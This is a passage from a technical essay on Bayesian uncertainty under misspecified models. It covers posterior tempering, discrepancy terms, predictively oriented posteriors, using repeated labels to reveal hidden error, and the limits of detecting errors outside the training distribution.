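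$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ln p(D \mid \theta)\big] = \mathrm{Var}_\eta\big[\ln p(D \mid \theta)\big] \ge 0$$

A variance can't be negative, so cooling never worsens the average candidate's fit to the training data. If cooling also improves forecasts on new data, the standard posterior was not fully using the training data.

An analyst therefore can't decide whether to raise or lower T just from knowing that the model is misspecified. In the earlier example with two groups, the model assumed too little noise in one and too much in the other, so correct intervals required T = 4 for the first and T = 0.25 for the second. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression overfitted, and SafeBayes flattened its posterior by raising T to about 2.5. A network whose likelihood allows for too much label noise underfits, so it needs a T below 1.

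Ng and colleagues point out that the two communities also have different aims. Statisticians who flatten posteriors usually want reliable conclusions about parameters, often from small, noisy datasets, while researchers who sharpen them want good forecasts from large networks and nearly noiseless data. For a correct, regular model with d parameters, uncertainty about the parameters adds about d/(2n) to the expected log loss at any temperature. With 10 parameters and 1,000 observations, that is 0.005, so the temperature hardly matters for forecasts. Neural networks are not regular, because many different settings of the weights give the same function, and nobody has a general formula for how temperature affects their forecasts.

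A correct model can also forecast better at a temperature other than T = 1. The standard posterior is optimal on average over truths drawn from the prior, but the actual truth may be unusual under that prior. Ng and colleagues cite a proof that, when only the likelihood is tempered, T = 1 is best only if more data would leave the fit to the existing training data unchanged. If more data would improve that fit on average, a slightly colder posterior forecasts better.

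### Bayesian Q-learning

van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found the effect in a setting without curated labels or data augmentation. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each action. It learns by reducing the gap between its estimate and the reward received plus its estimate for the next state. A Bayesian agent draws one network from the posterior, follows it for a while and then draws another, so its uncertainty makes it try different actions. A posterior that is too sharp should therefore harm exploration.

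Colder agents nevertheless scored higher on a set of small Atari-style games, even on the game used to tune the agent's settings at T = 1. An ensemble at T = 0 also did better than the standard posterior on Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration.

They traced much of the problem to the prior. The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a normal distribution and were closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior took one line of code and clearly improved the scores at T = 1. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks improved them further, and in three games the scores almost matched those at T = 0. Neither change helped the agents much at T = 0.

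The evidence about the likelihood is harder to interpret. The usual model assumes that the gaps between estimates are normally distributed, but statistical tests rejected this in every environment. When van der Vaart and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with one fitted to the gaps of a trained agent, T = 1 did better than T = 0 in every game except one, where the agents learned nothing. But all these agents scored far below those with only a better prior, and the sharp peaks of the fitted distributions probably made training difficult. The cold posterior effect therefore disappeared without the agents improving, so an analyst should look at the scores themselves as well as the difference between temperatures.

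### Accurate samples that fail on shifted inputs

A good result at T = 1 on familiar data doesn't carry over to changed inputs. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples averaged 70.9% accuracy, about the same as a single network and well below the ensemble's 77.0%. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains this failure and reports that, with the strongest pixelation, the posterior average scored 44% and a single network 69%. On clean photographs, the posterior average had been more than five points better.

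The simplest case is a dead pixel, such as a corner that is black in every training image of a handwritten digit. A unit in the network's first layer computes

$$z = \max\Big(0,\ b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

If pixel k has the value x_k = 0 in every training image, its weight w_k doesn't affect the predictions on those images, so the likelihood is the same for every value of w_k. With independent priors, the posterior of w_k therefore equals its prior, however many training images there are. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes w_k to zero.

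Suppose there are 100 dead pixels, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and a camera fault sets all these pixels to 1. The sum inside z then gains a random term with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. A unit whose sum was zero before the fault still outputs zero in the ordinary network. Across the posterior samples, its output is zero in half and positive in the rest, with an average of 0.40. Drawing more samples would estimate this average more precisely but would not move it towards zero. In a model that is linear in its weights, the positive and negative errors would cancel in the average forecast.

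The same thing happens along any direction in which the training inputs never vary. For example, if two pixels are always equal, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, have this problem when the patches don't vary in some direction.

Izmailov and colleagues stress that the cause is a posterior that fails to narrow, and that the model class does contain a good solution. Samples from such a posterior may disagree widely on the faulty images, but how widely depends on the chosen prior standard deviation. An ensemble trained with weight decay ignores the dead pixels, which protects it from the camera fault. But if those pixels carried useful information after training, every member would ignore it, and the spread of their predictions would not reveal the problem.

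Cooling is an unreliable remedy. It helped with some kinds of added noise, but made results worse on digits with changed brightness or added stripes, and hardly improved the average over all corruptions. A more direct remedy is a prior with a small variance in the directions that the training inputs don't cover. This made the networks more accurate on most corruptions, though they still did worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast.

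### Choosing a temperature

Tuning T makes sense when the aim is to forecast outcomes for inputs like those in the training data. For intervals around a parameter, the coverage rules in the previous section are more suitable. A reasonable procedure for forecasts is:

1. Correct known faults first. Use all the available labels, estimate the noise instead of fixing it, try a prior with heavier tails, and check whether augmentation changes the best T.
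2. Decide whether to temper the prior as well as the likelihood, and whether the forecasts will use the original noise level or the tempered one. Keep both choices fixed, because the best T depends on them.
3. Sample the posterior at several temperatures, including 1. Ng and colleagues used nine values from 10 down to 0.001.
4. Choose the T whose averaged forecast has the lowest log loss on held-out data. The best T for accuracy may be different.
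5. Measure the final performance on other data that played no part in the choice.

The grid search samples the posterior nine times, which takes a lot of computation. Ng and colleagues instead train one network, adjusting T along with the weights to maximise the tempered model's likelihood, and stop when the fit to held-out data no longer improves. They then sample the posterior only at that T. In their experiments, this did about as well as the grid search with a fraction of the computation. Adjusting T after training, with the weights fixed, worked less well.

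The held-out data should resemble the cases in which people will use the forecasts. If the data contain only images on which several labellers agreed, the chosen T will probably be too low for ambiguous images.

Even a well-chosen T doesn't measure shared error. Suppose the straight line fitted to a parabola has a fixed noise standard deviation of 0.2, and the forecasts use the tempered noise level. With plenty of held-out data between 0 and 1, log loss is lowest at T = 0.0156/0.04 = 0.39. This reduces the forecast's noise variance to 0.0156, the line's mean squared error, so the forecasts are as good on average as those from a model that estimates the noise. But part of that variance comes from the missing curvature, which the tuning treats as noise. The posterior for the line's height is as narrow as before, so it still excludes the truth at x = 0. Held-out points between 0 and 1 also can't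 make the choice of T reflect the much larger error at x = 2.

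## Keeping the posterior wide with discrepancy terms and predictive targets

Changing the learning rate or the temperature leaves the candidates as wrong as before. An analyst can also stop the posterior from collapsing by adding a term for whatever the model leaves out, or by aiming for a good combined forecast instead of a single best candidate. With an added term, the remaining width depends largely on prior knowledge about the error, while with a combined forecast it depends on how much mixing the candidates improves the fit to the data.

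### The discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to write each observation as

$$y_i = f(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here f is the model's output at the input xᵢ, εᵢ is noise, and δ is the discrepancy, an unknown function that describes how reality differs from the model. The method gives δ a Gaussian-process prior and then computes the posterior for θ, as *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) explains. The analyst chooses or estimates how large the discrepancy typically is and how quickly it varies with the input. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding the discrepancy term when the fitted model's residuals follow a smooth pattern, as they do for the straight line fitted to a parabola.

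The discrepancy term worked well in simulations of blood flow, where the data came from a model with three components and the fitted model had only two. In *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022), the simpler model's estimate of resistance became more biased as the effect of the missing component grew. With the term, the posterior covered the true value every time. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) found the same for several simulated individuals, although some of the posteriors were very wide. Sharing information between individuals about the discrepancy reduced the uncertainty by about a third for one parameter and almost half for the other.

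### The simple machine

O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, describes a less favourable example from a study he published with Brynjarsdóttir. A machine turns effort x into work y, and the model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the model leaves out friction, which reduces the output more at higher effort:

$$r(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

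The efficiency is the slope of this curve at x = 0. The table gives the posterior mean and standard deviation of β without a discrepancy term.

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
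| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 91 observations, the true efficiency is about 2 standard deviations from the posterior mean in the first range, 7 in the second and 17 in the third. Only the estimate from 31 observations at low effort is close to 0.65, and this is luck, since more data in that range lead to an estimate of 0.605.

O'Hagan then added a discrepancy term with a vague prior, centred on zero. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed 0.65. Forecasts at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, were accurate and improved with more data. At x = 6, outside that range, the forecast was still acceptable but did not improve with more data, and forecasts got worse at higher effort.

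### Why the data cannot separate the parameter from the discrepancy

For any value of β, the discrepancy δ(x) = r(x) − βx makes the model match reality exactly. If β = 0.65, δ falls from 0 at x = 0 to −0.43 at x = 4. If β = 0.565, δ stays between −0.09 and 0.06. Both pairs of β and δ give the same curve, so no amount of data between x = 0 and x = 4 can distinguish them. Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem in *Learning model discrepancy*, where the Gaussian process compensates for bad parameter values and leaves the likelihood nearly flat.

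The estimate of β therefore depends on the prior for δ. A prior centred on zero favours small discrepancies, and so favours 0.565 over the truth. Suppose the analyst knows the curve between 0 and 4 perfectly, puts a flat prior on β, and assumes that the correlation between discrepancies at two inputs falls with their distance d as e^(−d/4). The posterior mean of β is then 0.545. If the analyst assumes a typical discrepancy of 0.1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.023 and the truth is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, outside a 95% interval. If the analyst assumes 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.069 and the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away, inside the interval.

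Physical knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. Friction has no effect at zero effort and reduces the output more as effort rises. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan therefore required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The zero slope at x = 0 forces the efficiency β to equal the slope of the real curve there, which is 0.65. The condition at x = 0.5 alone rules out any β below 0.62, the slope of the real curve at that point. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, report that a prior of this kind performs well but is hard to obtain. Few people could say in advance what shape the error of a complex simulator has.

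Other remedies make the parameter identifiable by redefining it. In *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, Plumlee (2017) objects that the standard method leaves the parameter undefined, which makes its posterior broader than necessary. His prior requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the effect of changing the parameter. For the simple machine, the integral of xδ(x) must therefore be zero, which makes β the least-squares slope, about 0.565. This slope is a sensible target for forecasts within the range of the data, but it isn't the machine's efficiency.

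Li and Xiong instead fix the average discrepancy at a constant c that the analyst chooses. Between 0 and 4, the average effort is 2 and the average output is 1.149, so

$$\beta = \frac{1.149 - c}{2}$$

The default of c = 0 gives 0.575. Getting 0.65 requires c = −0.151, so the analyst would have to know how much work is lost to friction on average.

Extrapolation needs even more prior knowledge. Suppose we add a discrepancy term to the line fitted to a parabola. The term has a typical size of 0.075, which matches the line's errors between x = 0 and x = 1, and its values at points a distance d apart have correlation e^(−d). Even with unlimited data from that range, the 95% interval for the curve's height at x = 2 extends only about 0.3 either side of its centre, while the true height is about 2 above the centre.

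### Gibbs posteriors with robust losses

A different way to deal with a wrong model is to replace the log loss. A Gibbs posterior weights candidates by any loss ℓ the analyst chooses:

$$p_\ell(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, \exp\left\{-w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, \theta)\right\}$$

With the log loss, w is the learning rate and w = 1 gives the standard posterior. A robust loss limits the influence of extreme outcomes. Huber's loss, for example, grows with the square of the error up to a threshold and linearly beyond it.

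The faulty sensor adds 10 to one reading in a hundred, which raises the fitted line by 0.1 under squared error. Under Huber's loss with a threshold of 0.3, each faulty reading pulls on the line no more than an error of 0.3 would, so the line rises by only about 0.003. But the line still misses the parabola by about 0.17 at x = 0 because it is straight.

Changing the loss can also help where changing the learning rate cannot, as in Wu and Martin's medical example, in which the logistic model converged to the wrong threshold. Jewson reports that Syring and Martin used a Gibbs posterior in 2017 to estimate this kind of threshold without modeling the whole curve.

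A Gibbs posterior still collapses onto a single candidate if that candidate has the lowest expected loss, because the log odds in its favour grow in proportion to n, as they did for the KL-closest model. The width must also be set separately, because rescaling the loss by w changes the width but not the target, and the loss itself doesn't determine the right scale. Jewson notes that analysts therefore choose w by much the same rules as the learning rate, or modify the loss. He adds that robust losses lose some efficiency if the model is correct.

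### Scoring the average forecast

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a posterior that need not settle on one candidate. Their starting point is that Bayes' rule also solves an optimisation problem. Of all distributions Q over the candidates, the standard posterior minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ln p(y_i \mid \theta)\, dQ(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi)$$

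where Π is the prior. With log loss, the predictively oriented posterior minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \int p(y_i \mid \theta)\, dQ(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi)$$

The standard and predictive objectives differ only in the order of the logarithm and the integral. The standard objective averages the log losses of single models, while the predictive one averages the models' predictions first and then takes the log loss. The influence of the prior fades in both as n grows.

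The standard objective averages the candidates' losses. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so keeping several candidates doesn't improve the objective, and all the weight goes to the KL-closest one. The predictively oriented posterior uses the log loss of the mixture, which can be lower than that of every member, as it was for the fair coin with candidates 0.2 and 0.8. It therefore keeps both of those candidates.

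### Two peaks, and a peak that is too narrow

Suppose half the data come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1), while the model is N(θ, 1). The expected log loss for a single value of θ is 0.92 + (5 + θ²)/2, which is lowest at θ = 0.

| Distribution over θ | Average log loss of single models | Log loss of their average |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Half on −2 and half on 2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |

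The standard posterior concentrates on 0, between the two peaks, where outcomes are fairly rare. Its 95% forecast interval, from −1.96 to 1.96, contains only 48% of the outcomes. The predictively oriented posterior concentrates on −2 and 2 with equal weight. Its forecast then matches the true distribution, so no other forecast can do better.

A short calculation shows when spreading the weight helps. Start with all the weight on 0 and move a small share ε to another value θ. The expected log loss changes by approximately

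$$\varepsilon\,\big(1 - R(\theta)\big), \qquad R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(y \mid \theta)}{p(y \mid 0)}\right]$$

with the expectation over the true distribution. For the data with two peaks, R(θ) = cosh(2θ), which exceeds 1 for every θ other than 0, so moving weight away from 0 lowers the loss.

Suppose instead that the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Every candidate is too wide, and mixing candidates with different means only adds variance. R(θ) = e^(−0.375θ²) is below 1 for every θ other than 0, so moving even a little weight away from 0 raises the loss. Larger moves also raise it, because the loss is convex in Q. The predictively oriented posterior therefore collapses onto 0 too, and its forecast has twice the correct standard deviation.

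McLatchie and colleagues call a wrong model trivially misspecified if no mixture of its members forecasts better than the best single member. A predictively oriented posterior can collapse onto that member even though the model is wrong, so a collapse doesn't prove that the model is right. For the same reason, comparing this posterior with the standard Bayesian one misses some wrong models.

For other wrong models, they prove that their posterior has lower expected forecast error than the standard posterior once the sample is large enough. If some mixture equals the truth, the forecasts approach it and their intervals have the right coverage in the limit. If the model is correct, the loss relative to a standard or Gibbs posterior is small and vanishes as n grows. The proofs assume independent data and a prior that gives enough weight to the good candidates.

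### Related methods

Several other methods also score the combined forecast:

- Stacking takes a fixed list of models and chooses the weights whose mixture has the lowest log loss on points left out of the fitting. It usually returns a single set of weights with no prior on them. McLatchie and colleagues note a close link to their own method: for a finite list of bounded regression models scored by squared error, their objective without the prior term is a known optimal way to combine forecasts.
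- PAC-m-Bayes, which Morningstar and others published in 2022, draws m candidates at random from Q and scores their average. At m = 1 this is the standard objective, and it approaches the predictive one as m grows. In the example with two peaks, an even split between −2 and 2 has an expected loss of 3.74 at m = 2, which is worse than 3.42 for a single model at 0. At m = 4 it is about 2.5, so the split wins.
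- Predictive variational inference, by Lai and Yao (2024), restricts Q to a convenient family of distributions and also penalises its distance from the standard posterior. McLatchie and colleagues object that this penalty makes the result a compromise between forecasting and estimating the parameter.
- Shen and others (2025) developed a version for deterministic simulators that compares simulated outcomes with real ones instead of using log loss. McLatchie and colleagues extended the approach to any proper score, meaning a score that rewards honest forecasts.

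### Evidence from real and simulated data

In their largest test, McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness in different colours. The model was a regression with 21 parameters and normal noise of constant size, but redshifts have a long upper tail. Intervals from the standard posterior were too narrow at stated levels above 90%. The predictively oriented posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss on held-out data. This is good evidence against the standard posterior for this model, but the comparison did not include a regression with heavier tails, which might have fixed much of the problem more easily.

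McLatchie and colleagues also modelled 5,988 golf putts with a logistic regression of success on distance. The standard posterior concentrated on one curve, whereas the predictively oriented posterior had two peaks for the effect of distance. They suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. The data can't confirm this, because the score for each putt depends only on the average probability of success at that distance. Two equal-sized groups that succeed 80% and 40% of the time fit exactly as well as one group that succeeds 60% of the time. The two peaks could instead mean that the true curve isn't logistic.

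House prices in Boston gave a similar result. The posterior had two peaks and gave better forecasts, but the data contain a cluster of districts at $50,000 only because the records cap prices at that value. The extra peak is a useful prompt to look at the data, but explaining it requires other information.

In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) applied the idea to physical models. They simulated the spread of a contaminant in groundwater and recorded its concentration at 64 points. The model they fitted left out dispersion, the extra spreading that uneven ground causes. The standard posterior became narrow around wrong values for the water's velocity and the diffusion coefficient. The predictively oriented posterior stayed wider, was less biased, and gave intervals that enclosed the data.

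They then added a simplified dispersion term to the equations, which they hope will extrapolate better than a discrepancy added to the output. This made the forecasts more precise and reduced the bias in the diffusion coefficient, but increased the bias in the velocity. The velocity was less biased under the predictive objective than under the standard one. The results are promising, but they come from one simulated dataset.

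White and colleagues also ran a simpler test, fitting a straight line to 40 points from a curve. If the loss treats all 40 points as one joint outcome, the misfit that no line can remove multiplies every candidate's likelihood by the same factor, so it can't widen the posterior. Scoring each point separately lets that misfit affect the posterior's width. When they switched from joint to separate scoring, the sum of the parameter variances rose from 0.44 to 1.96. They attribute the increase to ignoring the correlations between points, and they warn that this could affect extrapolation.

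### The costs of a predictive target

Computing a predictively oriented posterior is harder. McLatchie and colleagues represent it by a group of candidates, 16 to 256 in most experiments, that move together and repel one another. The analyst has to tune the number of candidates, the step size and the learning rate. McLatchie and colleagues describe simple versions of the algorithm as infeasible for problems with many parameters, which would include most neural networks.

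When a simulator is slow, the main difficulty is the number of runs required. White and colleagues used 100 random candidates to estimate the standard and predictive losses for the straight line. The standard loss estimate was off by at most about 20%, but the predictive loss estimate was off by as much as 600%. The average likelihood depends on the few candidates that fit well, and a small sample can easily miss them. Estimating the predictive loss accurately took 10,000 candidates at each step of the optimisation. For the contaminant, they used an approximation with 100 model runs per step, which still meant a million runs over 10,000 steps.

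The analyst also has no simple way to update the result when a new observation arrives. Under the predictive objective, a candidate's value depends on which outcomes the other candidates already explain, so the analyst must keep the old data and solve the whole problem again. Bayes' rule avoids this because the current posterior serves as the prior for the next observation.

The parameters also lose some of their direct meaning. When the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for data with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the predictively oriented posterior for the mean approaches N(0, 3), because averaging the candidates over that distribution gives the correct variance of 4. With 10,000 observations, the sample mean has a standard error of 0.02, while the posterior standard deviation is about 1.7. The posterior's spread describes the extra variation in the outcomes, so reading it as uncertainty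 about the mean would greatly overstate that uncertainty. Even when the model is correct, the learning rate in McLatchie and colleagues' proofs makes the posterior's width shrink like n^(−1/4), much more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2).

The posterior can respond only to errors that affect the fit. Suppose the noise standard deviation for the line fitted to a parabola is fixed at its correct value, 0.1, and Q is normal. With unlimited data between 0 and 1, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at x = 0 stays near 0.12 and the error is 0.18, so a 95% interval covers the truth. At x = 2 the standard deviation is about 0.34 and the error is 2.2, so the truth is still more than six standard deviations away.

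## Deciding which shared errors the training distribution cannot reveal

All the repairs so far respond only to errors that affect the fit to the training data. Whether an estimator trained on one distribution can flag an error that all its candidates share therefore depends on where the error lies. There are four possibilities:

- The error affects inputs that the training distribution produces, and the labels there are reliable. More labelled data from that distribution will reveal it.
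- The error affects inputs of this sort but looks like noise, because the model treats inputs with different outcomes as if they were the same. Revealing it takes repeated labels for the same input.
- The error affects inputs outside the support. No amount of data from the training distribution can reveal it.
- The labels themselves are systematically wrong. Held-out labels are then wrong in the same way, so only an independent measurement can reveal the error.

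### Errors that more labels reveal

The straight line fitted to a parabola is wrong by 0.167 at x = 0, which is inside the support of the training distribution. Its posterior does not reveal this error, but the residuals of held-out points do once there are enough labels. It takes about 3/p labels to reach a region of probability p.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) gives a similar example for yes-or-no outcomes. The true probability varied slowly with the input in some places and rapidly in others. With a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process both gave low uncertainty estimates where they had failed to fit the rapid variation. A network trained to predict its own uncertainty instead gave high estimates in a region that it fitted well. Comparing the forecasts with the share of positive labels in each small region could have corrected all three.

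An analyst can use such comparisons to train a second model to predict the first one's errors, as Lahlou and colleagues do in *DEUP*. The analyst also needs an estimate of the noise, because a large error may only reflect an unpredictable outcome.

### Errors that look like noise

Suppose a model predicts from X-ray scans whether a bone needs a cast, and gives a probability of 50% for every scan. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes two different explanations. The scans may all be ambiguous, so that a doctor is equally likely to decide for or against a cast on each one. Or half the scans may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half a bone that doesn't, and the model can't tell them apart. Half the labels are positive in both cases, so the model passes a calibration check in both.

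A second opinion on each scan separates the two explanations, provided the doctors judge independently:

| Two labels for one scan | All scans ambiguous | All scans clear, but the model can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "cast" | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Both say "no cast" | 25% | 50% |

Two labels for the same scan agree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and always if they are clear. Ten scans with two labels each are usually enough to tell which is the case, since the chance that all ten pairs would agree if the scans were ambiguous is 1 in 1,024.

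Without further assumptions, a single label per scan can't show whether the scans are ambiguous. If one fair coin toss permanently fixed the label of each possible scan, every scan would have a definite answer. But if no scan occurred twice, the training labels would still be a series of independent fair tosses, exactly as they would be if every scan were ambiguous. A better model may find a pattern in the labels if similar scans have similar answers, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the scans are ambiguous.

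Pairs also measure how large the hidden error is. Let p(x) be the true probability at input x. Among the inputs to which the model gives the same forecast, let m be the average of p(x) and V its variance. Then

$$\Pr(\text{both labels positive}) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x)^2\right] = m^2 + V$$

If the forecast is calibrated, it equals m, and V is its mean squared error relative to the true probabilities. If half the scans have a true probability of 0.8 and half 0.2, V is 0.09 and a scan's two labels agree 68% of the time. A hundred pairs of labels would normally be enough to distinguish this from the 50% agreement expected if every scan had a true probability of 0.5.

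For numerical outcomes, the noise variance can be estimated as half the average squared difference between two measurements at the same input. For the parabola, this would give 0.01, which would show that the remaining 0.0056 of the line's fitted noise variance is the line's error.

### Training a model on pairs

Johnson and colleagues build this idea into the training. Their model predicts the first of two labels for an input, and then predicts the second label after seeing the first. They compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. If the model's probabilities are right, the first label carries no new information about the second. The estimated variance for a label y is

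$$\hat V(y \mid x) = \hat p(y \mid x)\,\big[\hat p(y \mid y, x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\big]$$

where p̂(y | y, x) is the predicted probability that the second label is y, given that the first one was. For ambiguous scans this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For clear scans that the model can't tell apart it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and its square root, 0.5, is exactly how far each forecast is from the true probability of 0 or 1.

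If the model's forecasts of pairs are calibrated, V̂ provably equals the mean squared error of its probabilities. The true probability is then within √(V̂/β) of the forecast for at least a fraction 1 − β of inputs. For example, with V̂ = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, it is within 0.1 of the forecast for at least 95% of inputs. For yes-or-no outcomes, a held-out set of pairs gives valid intervals even when the model is poorly calibrated. These guarantees hold on average over inputs from the same distribution.

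The method did well on photographs with at least 50 human labels each, where the task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. Johnson and colleagues also made a harder version of the task by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each photograph.

| Method | Estimated variance, original task | Actual squared error, original task | Estimated variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
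|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled but its spread did not change, while the estimate from the pairs followed the error closely. The pair model was as accurate as the ensemble on the original task.

In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a network to imitate experts who crossed a frozen lake while avoiding one unsafe patch, but deliberately hid the patch's location from the network half the time. Ordinary imitation would sometimes have led it across the patch. They instead trained the network on pairs of routes that avoided the same patch, and rejected any route whose predicted probability changed too much when the network was given that route as the first of a pair. When the patch was hidden, this left only routes around the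 lake.

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method from two labels per input to k. Their predictor gives a mixture of possible probabilities, such as "half the scans at 0 and half at 1". It is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true probabilities are distributed that way. They prove that the predictor's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average over those inputs, whatever the data distribution. An analyst can make an existing classifier approximately higher-order calibrated by grouping inputs with similar forecasts, collecting k labels for each input in a sample from each group, and recording how the labels divide.

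Two labels per scan determine only the mean and variance of the true probabilities. Suppose the probability is 0.8 for half the scans and 0.2 for the other half. Now suppose instead that it is 0 for 18% of scans, 1 for another 18% and 0.5 for the remaining 64%. Two or even three labels per scan have the same distribution in both cases, although only the second case includes scans with a certain answer. With four labels per scan, all four agree for 41% of scans in the first case and 44% in the second, so a large enough sample can tell the cases apart.

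Repeated labels are often unavailable. As Ahdritz and colleagues note, a patient's health outcome occurs only once. An analyst can instead check the residuals against variables that the model leaves out. When repeated labels are available, they have to be independent, because a doctor who has seen a colleague's verdict may simply repeat it.

### Why a better loss function does not help

Some methods try to avoid the need for repeated labels by training a network to output a distribution Q over possible probabilities, with a loss L(Q, y) that compares Q with a single label y. The X-ray example shows why this can't work in general. Half the labels are positive under both explanations, so the expected loss of any Q is

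$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(Q, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2} L(Q, 0)$$

in both cases. The same Q therefore minimises the loss whether the scans are ambiguous or clear, but the right answer is different.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, found that the usual losses fail two minimal requirements even for a single coin tossed repeatedly. The reported uncertainty should decrease on average as tosses accumulate, and Q should eventually concentrate on the true probability of heads.

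One common loss averages an ordinary score, such as squared error, over Q. If a toss lands heads, a Q split evenly between heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 has an average squared error of (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, while a Q with all its weight on 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The figures are the same for tails. Moving all of Q's weight to its mean never increases this loss, so the trained network's Q is completely certain of one probability after any number of tosses.

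Another common loss adds a penalty of strength λ for moving away from a uniform Q. Bengs and colleagues prove that Q collapses too early if λ is too small and never settles on the truth if λ is too large. In their simulations with a fair coin, they measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. With λ = 0.00001, the uncertainty was 0 after ten tosses, and with λ = 10, it was still 4.87 after 100,000. A coin with a 5% chance of heads gave nearly the same values, so the choice of λ largely determined the measured uncertainty.

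The proofs may leave a gap between values of λ that are too small and values that are too large. But even a λ that worked for one coin would not separate ambiguous scans from clear ones, because the argument from equal expected losses applies to every loss on single labels.

### Errors outside the support

Repeated labels can't help where there are no labels. Two worlds can have the same training distribution, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and outcomes that follow y = x² plus the same noise, and differ only beyond x = 1. In world A, the curve becomes less steep and reaches 1.83 at x = 2, which is the height of the fitted line there. In world B, the curve continues as a parabola and reaches 4. If a prediction counts as wrong when it is off by more than 1, the line's prediction at x = 2 is right in world A and wrong in world B.

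Now take any method that decides from the training data D whether to flag the prediction at x = 2. It may use the posterior's width, an ensemble's spread, the distance to the nearest training point, or a random number. D has the same distribution in both worlds, so the method raises the flag with the same probability a in both. A flag in world A is a false alarm, and no flag in world B is a missed error. Therefore

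$$\Pr_A(\text{false alarm}) + \Pr_B(\text{missed error}) = a + (1 - a) = 1$$

Raising the flag 30% of the time gives a 30% chance of a false alarm in world A and a 70% chance of missing the error in world B. These two chances still sum to 1 with more training data, more ensemble members or held-out tests from the same distribution, because all of these use data that are identical in the two worlds. Unlabelled inputs at x = 2 don't help either, because they are the same in both worlds.

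The limit is nearly as strict for inputs that are merely rare. Suppose the two worlds differ only in a region that has probability p under the training distribution. The datasets can then differ only if at least one of the n training points falls in that region, so

$$\Pr_A(\text{false alarm}) + \Pr_B(\text{missed error}) \ge (1-p)^n$$

For p = 0.01%, the sum is still at least 0.90 with 1,000 training points.

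The argument is compatible with methods that rely on outside knowledge. An analyst who is sure that the curve keeps bending upwards can rule out world A and flag every prediction at x = 2. Discrepancy terms use this kind of knowledge, which the training data can't confirm.

New data can easily settle the question. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, one labelled observation at x = 2 would distinguish a height of 1.83 from one of 4. Similarly, results from seven countries could correct the poll simulators in the other five because those results came from human respondents, whom the simulators had only imitated.

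Sometimes the missing inputs are combinations that never occur naturally. If patients in the records always took two drugs together, the data show only the drugs' joint effect, and patients who take just one are outside the support. An intervention, such as a trial that gives some patients only one of the drugs, supplies the missing cases.

### Assumptions that connect two distributions

Research on domain adaptation asks when a classifier trained on one distribution can work on another. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled data from the training distribution and unlabelled data from the test distribution. They considered three assumptions:

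- The inputs have similar distributions in training and testing.
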